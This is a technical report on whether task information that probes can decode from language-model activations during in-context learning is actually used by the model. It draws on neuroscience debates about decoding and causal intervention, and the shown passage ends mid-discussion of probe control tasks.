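# Decodable and Used Task Information in Language Models During In-Context Learning

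## What it means for a model to have task information

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that it infers from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the prompt *hot → cold, big → small, clean →*, a capable model continues with *dirty*, although the prompt never mentions opposites. This is called a few-shot prompt because it includes several worked examples before the query. A zero-shot prompt has only the query, in this case *clean →*, which leaves open whether the writer wants an opposite, a translation or a rhyme.

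Changing the examples would change the output, so the model's computation must at some point depend on what the examples have in common. Researchers can record that computation and train a simple classifier on the recordings, which can usually identify the task. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the classifier detects. Neuroscientists have long debated a similar question about recordings of brain activity.

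### From the prompt to the activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word, arrow and comma in the example is one token. The prompt then has ten positions, from *hot* at position 1 to the last arrow at position 10, and the model has to predict what comes next.

At each position, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) that initially encodes the token there. Each layer in turn processes these vectors and adds its output to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

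Each layer adds to the vectors through a small feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time, and through attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at position 10 gives a weight to each of the positions 1 to 10, gathers information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the vector at position 10. Heads cannot use information from later positions, so the model computes the vector at *hot* without access to *cold*, and that vector contains nothing about opposites in any layer. Information about the task can first appear at position 3. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position 10 by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and *dirty* should have one of the highest scores.

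An activation here is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and position. Many papers call this a "representation", and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the two words interchangeably. This section uses "activation" because "representation" suggests that the numbers stand for something in the model's own processing, and whether they do is the question at issue.

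Llama-3.1-8B, one of six models that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. With one vector per layer and position, our ten-token prompt produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers, so a classifier has many places to find a difference between two tasks.

### Task identity, answer and format

"Task information" can mean at least three things: which task the prompt demonstrates (task identity), the answer, or the answer's format. Here, the task is giving opposites, the answer is *dirty*, and the format is one lower-case English word with no full stop after it.

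A small edit to the prompt can change the answer, the task or the format while leaving the other two the same. If *tall* replaces *clean*, the answer becomes *short*, but the task and format stay the same. If the prompt reads *large → big, cold → chilly, filthy →*, the answer can still be *dirty* in the same format, but the task is now to give synonyms. If a full stop follows every example answer, the model should write *dirty* with a full stop, which changes the format but not the task or the word.

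Measuring one of these may reveal nothing about the others, and titles do not always make clear which one the researchers measured. The title *Steerable but Not Decodable*, for example, is easy to misread. Nadaf used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's output layer to see which tokens rank highest, and counted a success when the correct output token was among the top ten. "Not decodable" therefore means that the logit lens did not find the correct output token. Task identity would probably have been easy to decode from the same runs, because each of Nadaf's prompt templates contains a word, such as "antonym" or "opposite", that identifies the task.

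Some experiments separate the meanings by design. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) wanted a vector that held the task without the answer. In their example, the prompt is *Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →* and the answer is *Yellow*. They replaced *Corn* with a dummy query, *Plum*, recorded the activation at the final arrow, and then used it on *Corn*. Because *Corn* was not in the prompt when the vector was computed, the model did not work out its colour at that stage. This precaution does not rule out a vector that encodes only the answer's format, such as "answer with one colour word".

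Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent task information is format. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found that activations did not carry over between two versions of a capitalisation task that differed only by a full stop, and concluded that the model encodes output templates rather than an abstract task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that the vectors they extracted often favoured words of the right output type, but that a vector rebuilt from its top words usually performed the task badly, so the original vectors contained more than output vocabulary. Both results concern "task representations" in a loose sense, and they conflict less once "task" is defined, because an output template is also different from a list of likely output words.

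Identifying a task also means distinguishing it from a particular set of alternatives. The classifiers in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) chose among 14 tasks, so guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. A classifier that can tell opposites from country capitals may be detecting country names, and may fail to tell opposites from synonyms.

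### Decodable and used

Task information is decodable when a researcher can train a classifier to recover it from the model's activations with accuracy above suitable controls. The controls are meant to catch cases like the country names. Task information is used when it affects the model's behaviour through the model's own later computation.

The first definition concerns only the activations and the researcher's classifier. If a researcher records activations at layer 12 and then deletes every later layer, the model can no longer answer anything, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. Even high accuracy is therefore not, by itself, evidence about what the deleted layers would have done.

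*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the second definition by splitting the model in two at some layer. The later half uses a piece of information in the activation if the gradient of its output with respect to that piece is not zero, meaning that a small change to that piece would change the output.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property, such as the task, from activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run to see how the output changes. Ablation removes or overwrites a component, an activation or a direction to see what the model loses. A task vector, as extracted by Hendel and colleagues, is an activation from a few-shot prompt, usually at the last token before the answer, that makes the model perform the task when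 patched into a zero-shot run. A function vector has the same effect. Todd and colleagues originally computed it by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads chosen for their causal effect, but Nadaf and some others use the name for a difference between average activations.

### A coordinate that nothing reads

An invented model whose activation has only two numbers can show the difference between decodable and used task information. The model either gives the opposite of a word or translates it into Spanish. At the last arrow in the prompt, the activation is (1, 3) for every opposites prompt and (−1, −3) for every translation prompt. The rest of the model multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 0, then adds the results to get a score. If the score is positive, the model gives the opposite of the query word. If it is negative, the model gives the Spanish translation.

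A probe that uses only the first coordinate identifies the task every time by its sign, and a probe that uses only the second also identifies it every time. The two tasks lie 6 apart on the second coordinate and only 2 apart on the first, so with equal noise in both, the probe on the second would make fewer mistakes. The table shows the effect of changing one coordinate at a time for the query *clean*.

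| Activation | How it arises | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | Opposites prompt | 2 | *dirty* |
| (−1, −3) | Translation prompt | −2 | *limpio* |
| (1, −3) | Opposites prompt, second coordinate changed | 2 | *dirty* |
| (−1, 3) | Opposites prompt, first coordinate changed | −2 | *limpio* |

In the third row, a probe on the second coordinate would report a translation task with complete confidence, while the model still gives opposites. Setting that coordinate to 0 or to 1,000 would not change the model's output, so the model does not use the coordinate, even though the task is decodable from it.

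The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A researcher who finds the second coordinate first, changes it, and sees no effect might conclude that the model does not use task identity, even though it uses the other copy. Tucker and colleagues warn of this for information about grammar. When a model stores the same information twice, a probe may rely on one copy while the model's later layers use the other. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simpler example, an activation (y, y) that holds one yes-or-no fact twice. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the probe that relied on it fail, but a newly trained probe recovers the fact from the second without loss. The model's behaviour may break down or stay intact, depending on which copy the later computation uses. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs the fact, because the researcher has not removed it.

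For a model to use task information, some part of the activation must differ between tasks and the later computation must respond to that difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and applies the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. They call the first coordinate causally disconnected because changing it does not affect the output. They call the second dormant because changing it would affect the output, but it is 0 for every input. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. A gradient test alone would pass the dormant coordinate even though it contains no information. Tucker and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their test to a part of the activation that they assume holds the information.

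Unread directions exist in real models too. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special standing, so "direction" is a more accurate word than "coordinate". In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each MLP computes 3,072 internal numbers and then compresses them into the 768 of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues note that this step must discard at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, three quarters of the space. A probe on the MLP's internal numbers can use all 3,072. It is less obvious that the residual stream itself has directions that are never read at all, since every later head and MLP takes its input from there. For most of its directions, the sensible question is probably how much the output depends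 on them.

Before researchers can say that "the model uses a representation of the task," they have to specify whether "task" means the identity, the answer or the format, and then they have to intervene. Inserting the information tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Both tests are harder than in the invented model, where the output weights were known in advance and there were only two numbers to try. Even there, to learn what the second coordinate does, the researcher had to set the activation to (1, −3), which no prompt ever produces. In a real model, with many layers still to run after the intervention, behaviour in such a state may be a poor guide to what the model ordinarily does.

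## What neuroscience concluded about decodable and used information

Neuroscientists faced the gap between decodable and used information with much poorer access to brains than researchers have to language models. They can record only a small part of a brain at once, often indirectly, and their interventions are crude. They broadly share a working notion of a representation, which *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. A recording can show that a state carries information, but neuroscientists dispute whether it can also show that the state plays such a role.

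### Signals and receivers

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, start from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal over a noisy channel to a receiver that decodes it. They think neuroscientists have neglected the receiver, and they use a thermostat to explain why it matters. The temperature gauge is the transmitter, a wire is the channel and the heater is the receiver. Suppose an engineer measures a steady current in the wire. If the heater runs whenever current flows, the current keeps it on. If each new current flips the heater from on to off or back again, nobody can work out the current's effect without knowing which state the heater was in. If the heater responds only to the timing of pulses, a steady current does nothing. The engineer's reading is the same in all three cases.

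If a researcher can infer from a recording what an animal saw, the recorded activity contains information that the researcher can decode. Whether the rest of the cortex can receive that information depends partly on how the neurons are connected. The primary visual cortex (V1) sends signals to a neighbouring area called V2, and each V2 cell takes its input from a small patch of V1. Decoders of brain scans often combine activity from the whole of V1, so they may rely on a pattern that no V2 cell receives.

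The layout of V1 is another example. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points on the retina, which gives an experimenter a map of where things are. But other brain areas cannot observe this layout as an experimenter can, and it is hard to say how the physical distance between two cells could affect a third cell that gets signals from both. de-Wit and colleagues cite DF, a brain-damaged patient who is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to one another, even though researchers can reconstruct intact maps in DF's V1. This suggests, but does not prove, that the brain does not use the maps. The damage may lie in areas that normally receive signals from V1, in which case a healthy brain could still use the maps.

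de-Wit and colleagues reserve the word "information" for signals that a receiver uses, which is stricter than the mathematics requires. Shannon's measure of mutual information applies to any two quantities that vary together, whether or not anything downstream responds to them. Their argument does not depend on the word, however. In the terms of this report, they accept that the signals are decodable and deny that this makes them used.

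### The decoder's dictum

Most of the argument concerns multivariate pattern analysis, a family of methods for decoding brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in voxels, which are blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. Researchers used to average the voxels in a region, which hides any difference in the pattern across them. In a simple pattern analysis, participants look at striped gratings in one of two orientations over many trials. Each trial's activity in a region of N voxels is a point in N-dimensional space. Researchers train a linear classifier on some of the trials to find a boundary between the two orientations, and test it on the rest. They repeat this with different trials held out for testing and average the accuracy. If the average is reliably above chance, the patterns for the two orientations differ. A linear probe on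 a language model is the same procedure with activations in place of voxels.

Researchers often treat success in decoding information from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows. If a classifier succeeds, the information is somewhere in the activity. If the brain stores information in a code, some procedure must be able to decode it. Cells downstream plausibly add up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. The classifier can therefore stand in for those cells, and any information it finds is in a form the brain can use.

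Ritchie and colleagues think the inference from decodable to used information fails because a classifier is a poor stand-in for the brain's own readout. Neuroscientists already distrust non-linear classifiers, which can extract almost anything, but Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. Training finds whatever weighted sum separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes that sum.

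Researchers may not know which signal a classifier uses, even when it decodes successfully. For example, classifiers can distinguish orientations from voxel responses in V1, although each voxel should respond about equally to every orientation. Cells that prefer the same orientation cluster in columns about 2 millimetres wide in humans, and a typical voxel is wider than that. The classifiers may exploit a slightly uneven sampling of the columns, a larger bias linked to the map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the grating. V1 does represent orientation, but neuroscientists know this from recordings of single cells.

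Decoding can also work better in a brain area that is less specialised for the decoded information. Most cells in MT, an area specialised for visual motion, respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet in an fMRI experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Seymour and colleagues classified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from the human counterpart of MT. The dictum therefore can't be saved by trusting only the regions where decoding works best. Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that it is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI in a part of the macaque brain where single cells clearly distinguish one face from another, probably because cells with different preferences are too evenly mixed.

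To show that some neuroscientists do believe the dictum, Ritchie and colleagues list studies and reviews that state or imply it, several of them by people who developed the decoding methods. They also give examples of researchers who decode information without drawing the inference, for instance to show that attention changes activity in V1.

Decoding is still useful. Haxby and colleagues used it to show that the visual cortex contained information about faces even outside the area thought to specialise in them, a result that averaging would have missed. De-Wit and colleagues point out that the experimenter is sometimes the right receiver of the information, as when doctors try to find out whether a patient in a coma is conscious.

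### Linking decoding to behaviour

A classifier may not use brain signals in the same way the brain does, so an obvious remedy is to compare decoding with behaviour, which depends on how the brain uses those signals. In a 2007 study, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned participants' brains while they judged which of three categories a shape belonged to. The category was decodable from early visual cortex, which is laid out in maps like V1, and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. The researchers then analysed correct and incorrect trials separately. In the lateral occipital cortex, Ritchie and colleagues report, the category was decodable only on correct trials. de-Wit and colleagues add that when a participant made a mistake, the classifier for that area often made the same one. The classifier for early visual cortex also made errors, but they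 did not match the participants'.

The experiment is good evidence that decodable patterns differ in how they relate to behaviour, but weaker evidence that early visual cortex plays no part. This is because signals about shape reach the lateral occipital cortex through earlier areas, and the brain may transform a pattern several times before it affects an answer. De-Wit and colleagues also ask which brain area could receive signals from all of the lateral occipital cortex, as the classifier did.

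Intersection information is a statistical version of the same idea. It measures only the information that stimulus, activity and behaviour have in common. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues recommend it over looking separately at how activity relates to the stimulus and to behaviour. Suppose the strength of a region's activity follows the stimulus, while its timing follows the animal's habit of choosing the left-hand option. The region carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, but none of it is shared, so none of it counts as intersection information.

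Ritchie and colleagues don't think that predicting behaviour is enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information, because information in an unusable format can still correlate with the information that the brain uses. They want a psychological model that explains how the structure of brain activity leads to behaviour. In signal detection theory, for example, people decide faster when the evidence lies far from the boundary between two answers. Carlson and Ritchie trained classifiers to separate categories of objects and found that people responded faster to objects whose brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary. This links behaviour to the distance of the activity from the boundary as well as to which side it falls on.

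Using distances between activity patterns to predict reaction times makes coincidence less likely, but the evidence is still correlational. Pohl and colleagues describe a hypothetical brain area that receives spillover from an area involved in a decision but has no role in the decision. If the spillover preserved the distances between patterns, the uninvolved area would predict reaction times as well as the involved one. Ritchie and colleagues say only that such results point the way forward.

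### Irrelevant information in prefrontal cortex

According to a widely held hypothesis, the brain filters out information irrelevant to a task before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where evidence builds up towards a choice. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) tested this with two macaques, A and F. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots. A cue told them to judge either the main direction of movement or the main colour, and they answered by moving their eyes to one of two targets. Both monkeys learned to rely on the relevant feature and largely ignore the other.

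Mante and colleagues pooled 388 recordings of single cells and 1,014 of small groups of cells in and around an area that controls eye movements. They reduced the activity to its 12 largest patterns of variation. They then used regression to find four directions within those patterns, one each for the choice, the motion, the colour and the cue, which is close to what a linear probe does.

In both monkeys, irrelevant motion moved the activity along the motion direction about as far as relevant motion did. In monkey A, strong motion that the animal was supposed to ignore shifted the activity more than medium-strength motion that it was supposed to judge, although only the medium-strength motion had much effect on its choices. The same held for colour in monkey A. In monkey F, the colour signal was weak and hard to separate from the choice, and Mante and colleagues could not tell whether filtering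 had occurred. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) later applied a new method of analysis in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* and again found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

Neuroscientists are less certain how the brain ignores a signal that is present. Mante and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on a similar task and found that the cue changed how the network responded to its inputs, while the inputs stayed equally strong. The monkeys' neural activity was consistent with this. But *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two kinds of model to prefrontal recordings, one in which the cue changes the internal dynamics and one in which it subtly changes the inputs. The two performed equally well, so the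 recordings alone did not show which mechanism the brain uses.

The motion signal lies along nearly the same direction under both cues, but it affects the monkey's choice under only one of them. A signal can therefore be decodable all the time and used only some of the time, so a claim that a brain "uses" it has to specify the task.

### Silencing an area that predicts decisions

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) went beyond recording neural activity to compare MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity ramps up or down as a monkey accumulates evidence for a decision. Many neuroscientists thought that the brain adds up the evidence in LIP, or at least that the running total appears there.

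Katz and colleagues had two macaques watch a patch of motion for about a second and report its net direction by looking at one of two targets. To measure how closely each cell's activity followed the decision, they repeated an identical stimulus many times, sorted the trials by the monkey's choice, and compared the cell's activity in the two groups. The resulting measure, choice probability, is the probability that a trial from one group has more activity than a trial from the other, so 0.5 means the cell's activity is unrelated to the choice. Choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. They counted spikes in MT during the motion but in LIP just before the eye movement, which may explain part of the difference.

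They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences cells, and used electrodes a millimetre away to check that it had worked. The drug typically silenced a region about 2.5 millimetres in radius. Sensitivity here means how steeply a monkey's choices change as the motion gets stronger.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
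| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing LIP did not affect the monkeys' decisions about motion, even though its activity predicted those decisions better than the other area's did. Katz and colleagues also confirmed that the drug used to silence LIP could affect behaviour. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area 8.88% less often on average, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

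The main reply is that other areas compensated for the silenced LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. To limit help from the other half of the brain, they also ran six sessions with both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced LIP represents, and again saw no clear effect. They conceded that other areas might compensate too quickly for their method to detect.

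Later experiments made compensation more plausible. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) used drugs and genetically targeted methods to silence LIP on one side in four monkeys. The monkeys' decisions became biased, but the bias faded while the cells were still silent, and it was smaller in later sessions. An average over a whole session could miss such an effect. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an fMRI experiment by Wilke and colleagues that suggests which areas might compensate. After they silenced LIP on one side, several areas in both halves of the brain became more active on trials when the monkey still chose the affected side.

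Even MT can look unnecessary under some conditions. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* used light to suppress small groups of MT cells. This affected the monkeys' choices, but less as each session went on, and hardly at all when the stimulus and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. Katz and colleagues used a stimulus three times as long and still saw a large loss, presumably because they silenced far more of the area.

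Another reply concerns LIP's function. Katz and colleagues had placed a target in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells covered, and they noted that nobody had tried placing the moving stimulus there. Zhou and Freedman then compared the sensory and motor sides of decisions. According to their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, silencing the posterior parietal cortex, which contains LIP, impaired both sides but affected the sensory side more.

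Katz and colleagues showed that activity in a brain area can predict decisions well even when silencing that area causes no lasting loss. Given the later work, their result is poor evidence that LIP contributes nothing to decisions, because an area can contribute in an intact brain even if other areas can take over when it is silenced.

### Four dimensions of representation

By 2026 neuroscientists had many kinds of evidence for representations but no common vocabulary for comparing them. Pohl and colleagues propose four dimensions for the comparison. In their notation, *s* is the feature of interest, *r* is the neural response and *n* stands for other features. The entropy H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) measures uncertainty about the feature in bits. The mutual information I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s given r) measures how much knowing the response reduces that uncertainty.

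| Dimension | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How well can one infer the feature from the response? | I(s; r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | How much of the response's variation does the feature explain? | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | With the feature held fixed, is the response independent of other features? | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) |
| Functionality | Does later processing use the response's information about the feature? | Intervention on r |

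Decoding accuracy gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, since a better classifier might do better, and it has little bearing on the other three measures. Suppose half the prompts given to a language model are for finding opposites and half are for translating into Spanish, and half of each group have a full stop after each example answer. The activation at the last arrow takes a different value for each of the four combinations of task and format. A probe can identify the task perfectly, so sensitivity is 1. The activation varies by 2 bits, and the task accounts for 1 of them, so specificity is 1/2. With the task fixed, the activation still varies by 1 bit, all of it due to the full stop, so invariance to format is 1 − 1/1 = 0. A researcher who tested only for the task would not discover that the activation carries the format equally well.

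These measures also depend on which other features the researcher includes. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples that turn red as they ripen. A response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Researchers can avoid this by measuring sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed, comparing ripe green apples with unripe green ones.

Functionality is different because it is causal. Pohl and colleagues do not think that any statistic computed from recordings can establish it, because an unrecorded part of the brain might be driving both the response and the behaviour. They most value evidence from experiments that change the response while leaving the stimulus and the task alone. In one such experiment, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated MT cells that respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction, and monkeys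 became more likely to report motion in that direction.

Interventions can also give conflicting results. Pohl and colleagues count LIP as functional because stimulating it in another experiment changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. Katz and colleagues found that silencing LIP barely changed behaviour. They discounted the stimulation result because electrical stimulation can spread to connected areas and the effect had several possible explanations. The two findings are compatible if LIP can influence a decision that other areas can also make.

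### What carries over to language models

The argument against the dictum applies to language models almost unchanged, because it concerns what a classifier can show, whatever data the classifier is given. A linear probe is somewhat closer to the actual reader in a transformer than in a brain, because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a matrix, and so take weighted sums of it as the probe does. But the model may still not use the direction that the probe relies on, just as the invented model does not use its second coordinate.

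Anyone with a language model's weights can also check what each component receives, whereas the connections in a brain are only partly known. A probe trained on vectors from several positions or layers at once may find a pattern that no single component receives, just as the decoder that covers all of V1 may.

Many of the practical difficulties of recording from brains don't arise in language models. Every activation is available exactly, so researchers don't have to work with voxels that blur thousands of cells together or combine recordings from different days. A probe may still fail because of the wrong classifier or too little data, but not because the activations were measured imprecisely.

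Neuroscientists' choice probability method also isn't available for language models, because it relies on the brain responding differently to identical stimuli. A language model's activations are the same each time it processes a given prompt, apart from rounding, and random sampling of the next word happens only after the model has computed its scores. To compare a model's correct answers with its mistakes, as Williams and colleagues did with people, researchers have to use different prompts. The probe may then do worse on the mistakes just because those prompts are harder or less clear.

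Researchers can intervene more precisely in a language model than in a brain. Katz and colleagues silenced a ball of tissue and compared the monkey's performance with that of another session, typically a day apart. In a language model, a researcher can overwrite one direction at one position and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. Because the weights do not change between runs, the model cannot gradually recover in the way Jeurissen and colleagues saw over successive sessions, but later layers may still compensate for a loss within a single run. A null result therefore needs the same care as in LIP, including a check, like the free-choice task, that the intervention changed some behaviour.

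## Decoding the task from activations

Researchers decode a task from a language model's activations by training a classifier, called a probe, on them, much as neuroscientists decode the orientation of a grating from a brain scan. Training is quick, and Nadaf trained 1,272 probes in about 50 minutes. Choosing the prompts is harder, because a probe can use any difference between two sets of prompts, even one unrelated to the task.

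### From prompts to an accuracy

The researcher first chooses the tasks. Li and colleagues used 14, including antonyms, English to French, and picking the first, middle or last of five words. Cheng and Zhang used eight, among them capitalising a word, counting its letters and labelling its sentiment. With eight equally common tasks, random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time.

The researcher next chooses a prompt format, which should be the same for every task. Li and colleagues put "Q:" before every input and "A:" before every answer. The researcher then picks the layers and token positions to read activations from. Format tokens such as "Q", "A" and the colons are good positions because they are identical in every task, so any difference between their activations must come from earlier in the prompt.

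The researcher then runs the model on many prompts and stores one vector per prompt for each chosen layer and position. Li and colleagues used 100 vectors per task, 1,400 in all, and kept a quarter of them for testing. The data should be split by item rather than by prompt. Nadaf, for example, used eight templates to turn each input word into eight prompts, and put all eight in either the training set or the test set. After the split, the researcher trains the classifier and compares its test accuracy with chance and with controls.

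A classifier's accuracy on its training set is not evidence that the activations encode the task. An activation in Llama-3.2-3B, Cheng and Zhang's main model, has 3,072 numbers, and a linear classifier can almost always fit that many training examples perfectly, even with random labels.

### Two linear probes

The usual classifier is a softmax linear probe. For an activation *h*, it gives each task *t* a score

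s_t = a_t · h + b_t,

where a_t is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and b_t is a constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t given h) = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the average of −log p(correct task given h). On a test prompt, the probe picks the task with the highest probability.

Cheng and Zhang used a simpler rule. They averaged the training activations for each task to get a centroid μ_t, and assigned each test activation to the nearest one:

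predicted task = argmin_t ‖h − μ_t‖.

The nearest-centroid classifier is also a linear probe. The squared distance from h to μ_t is ‖h‖² − 2μ_t · h + ‖μ_t‖², and ‖h‖² is the same for every task, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest μ_t · h − ½‖μ_t‖². This is the softmax probe's score with the weights fixed at μ_t and the constant fixed at −½‖μ_t‖².

Fixed weights leave less room for overfitting, but they can miss information. For example, an activation might be (s + n, n), where s is 1 for opposites and −1 for translation, and n is unrelated to the task and averages zero. The centroids are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An opposites prompt with n = −3 gives (−2, −3), which is closer to the translation centroid. A trained probe can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which recovers s and classifies every prompt correctly.

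Cheng and Zhang's rule nevertheless did well on most of the positions they tried:

| Position | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the examples | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separator | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First token of the query | 12.5% | 62.5% | 83.3% | 70.8% |

Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/24, so the test set probably has only 24 prompts, three per task. A probe with a true accuracy of 88% would get all 24 right about one time in twenty. The apparent drop in accuracy at the query from layer 12 to layer 24 is a difference of three prompts.

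### What can inflate the accuracy

The 75% at layer 0 is suspicious because the model has barely begun to process the prompt. The last token of the examples belongs to an answer, which is in capitals for one task, a digit for another and "positive" or "negative" for a third. A probe can recognise many of these tasks from that token alone. Reading the activation at a shared format token only partly avoids this problem, because attention heads can copy information about the answers into the activations at later format tokens.

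A better remedy is to compare tasks that use the same words. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on nine tasks that select, reverse or shift words in a list, and accuracy remained high. But some of these tasks differ in the length of the list or the number of words in the answer. By my count, the nine tasks fall into five groups based on these two lengths, so a probe that detected only the lengths could reach 56% accuracy (5/9). A cleaner comparison would be between picking the first of five words and picking the last, since both lengths match.

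Differences in format are harder to remove afterwards. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three datasets, and a probe on Qwen3-14B told them apart with 100% accuracy. They then removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the chance level of 33.3%. But each dataset contained only one kind of reasoning, so removing the dataset information also removed the label. The probe would therefore have failed whether or not the model distinguishes kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that this step may remove genuine signal. The experiment does show that the original 100% was no evidence about reasoning, because a probe for the dataset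 also scored 100%.

The remedy is to vary the format independently of the label in the training data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for a different property, whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. One probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user requests, and another on both formats in both classes. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

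| Prompts | Format tied to class | Both formats in each class |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise benchmark formatting. Devbunova had matched the prompt lengths of the two training sets, so length does not explain this. The second probe did much better, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. For in-context tasks, a stricter test would be to train a probe on prompts with arrows and prompts with "Q:" and "A:", then test it on a third layout.

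When a probe fails on a new prompt layout, the model may still represent the information in a different form. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for whether a statement is true did not transfer consistently from bare statements to prompts asking whether the statement was correct. Probes trained separately on the two kinds of prompt mostly pointed in different directions.

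Items shared between training and test are easy to overlook in few-shot prompts. Cheng and Zhang drew five examples per prompt from 80 pairs of antonyms. A test prompt built this way has a 96% chance of sharing at least one pair with a set of ten training prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising familiar pairs. Dividing the pairs between training and test before building any prompts prevents this.

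Some baselines reveal shortcuts that the researcher has not thought of. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests from an activation recorded before the model wrote any. The score was 0.881, where 0.5 is chance, but prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe should be compared with that score rather than with chance. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained small transformers on arithmetic and decoded the remainder of the input number after division by 8. A probe did as well on a randomly initialised network, and on the raw digits, as on the trained network, since the remainder is the last digit in base 8. A task probe should likewise beat the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and on the words of the prompt.

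### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may also memorise its training data instead of finding the property in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that a given word had the same meaningless tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

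selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

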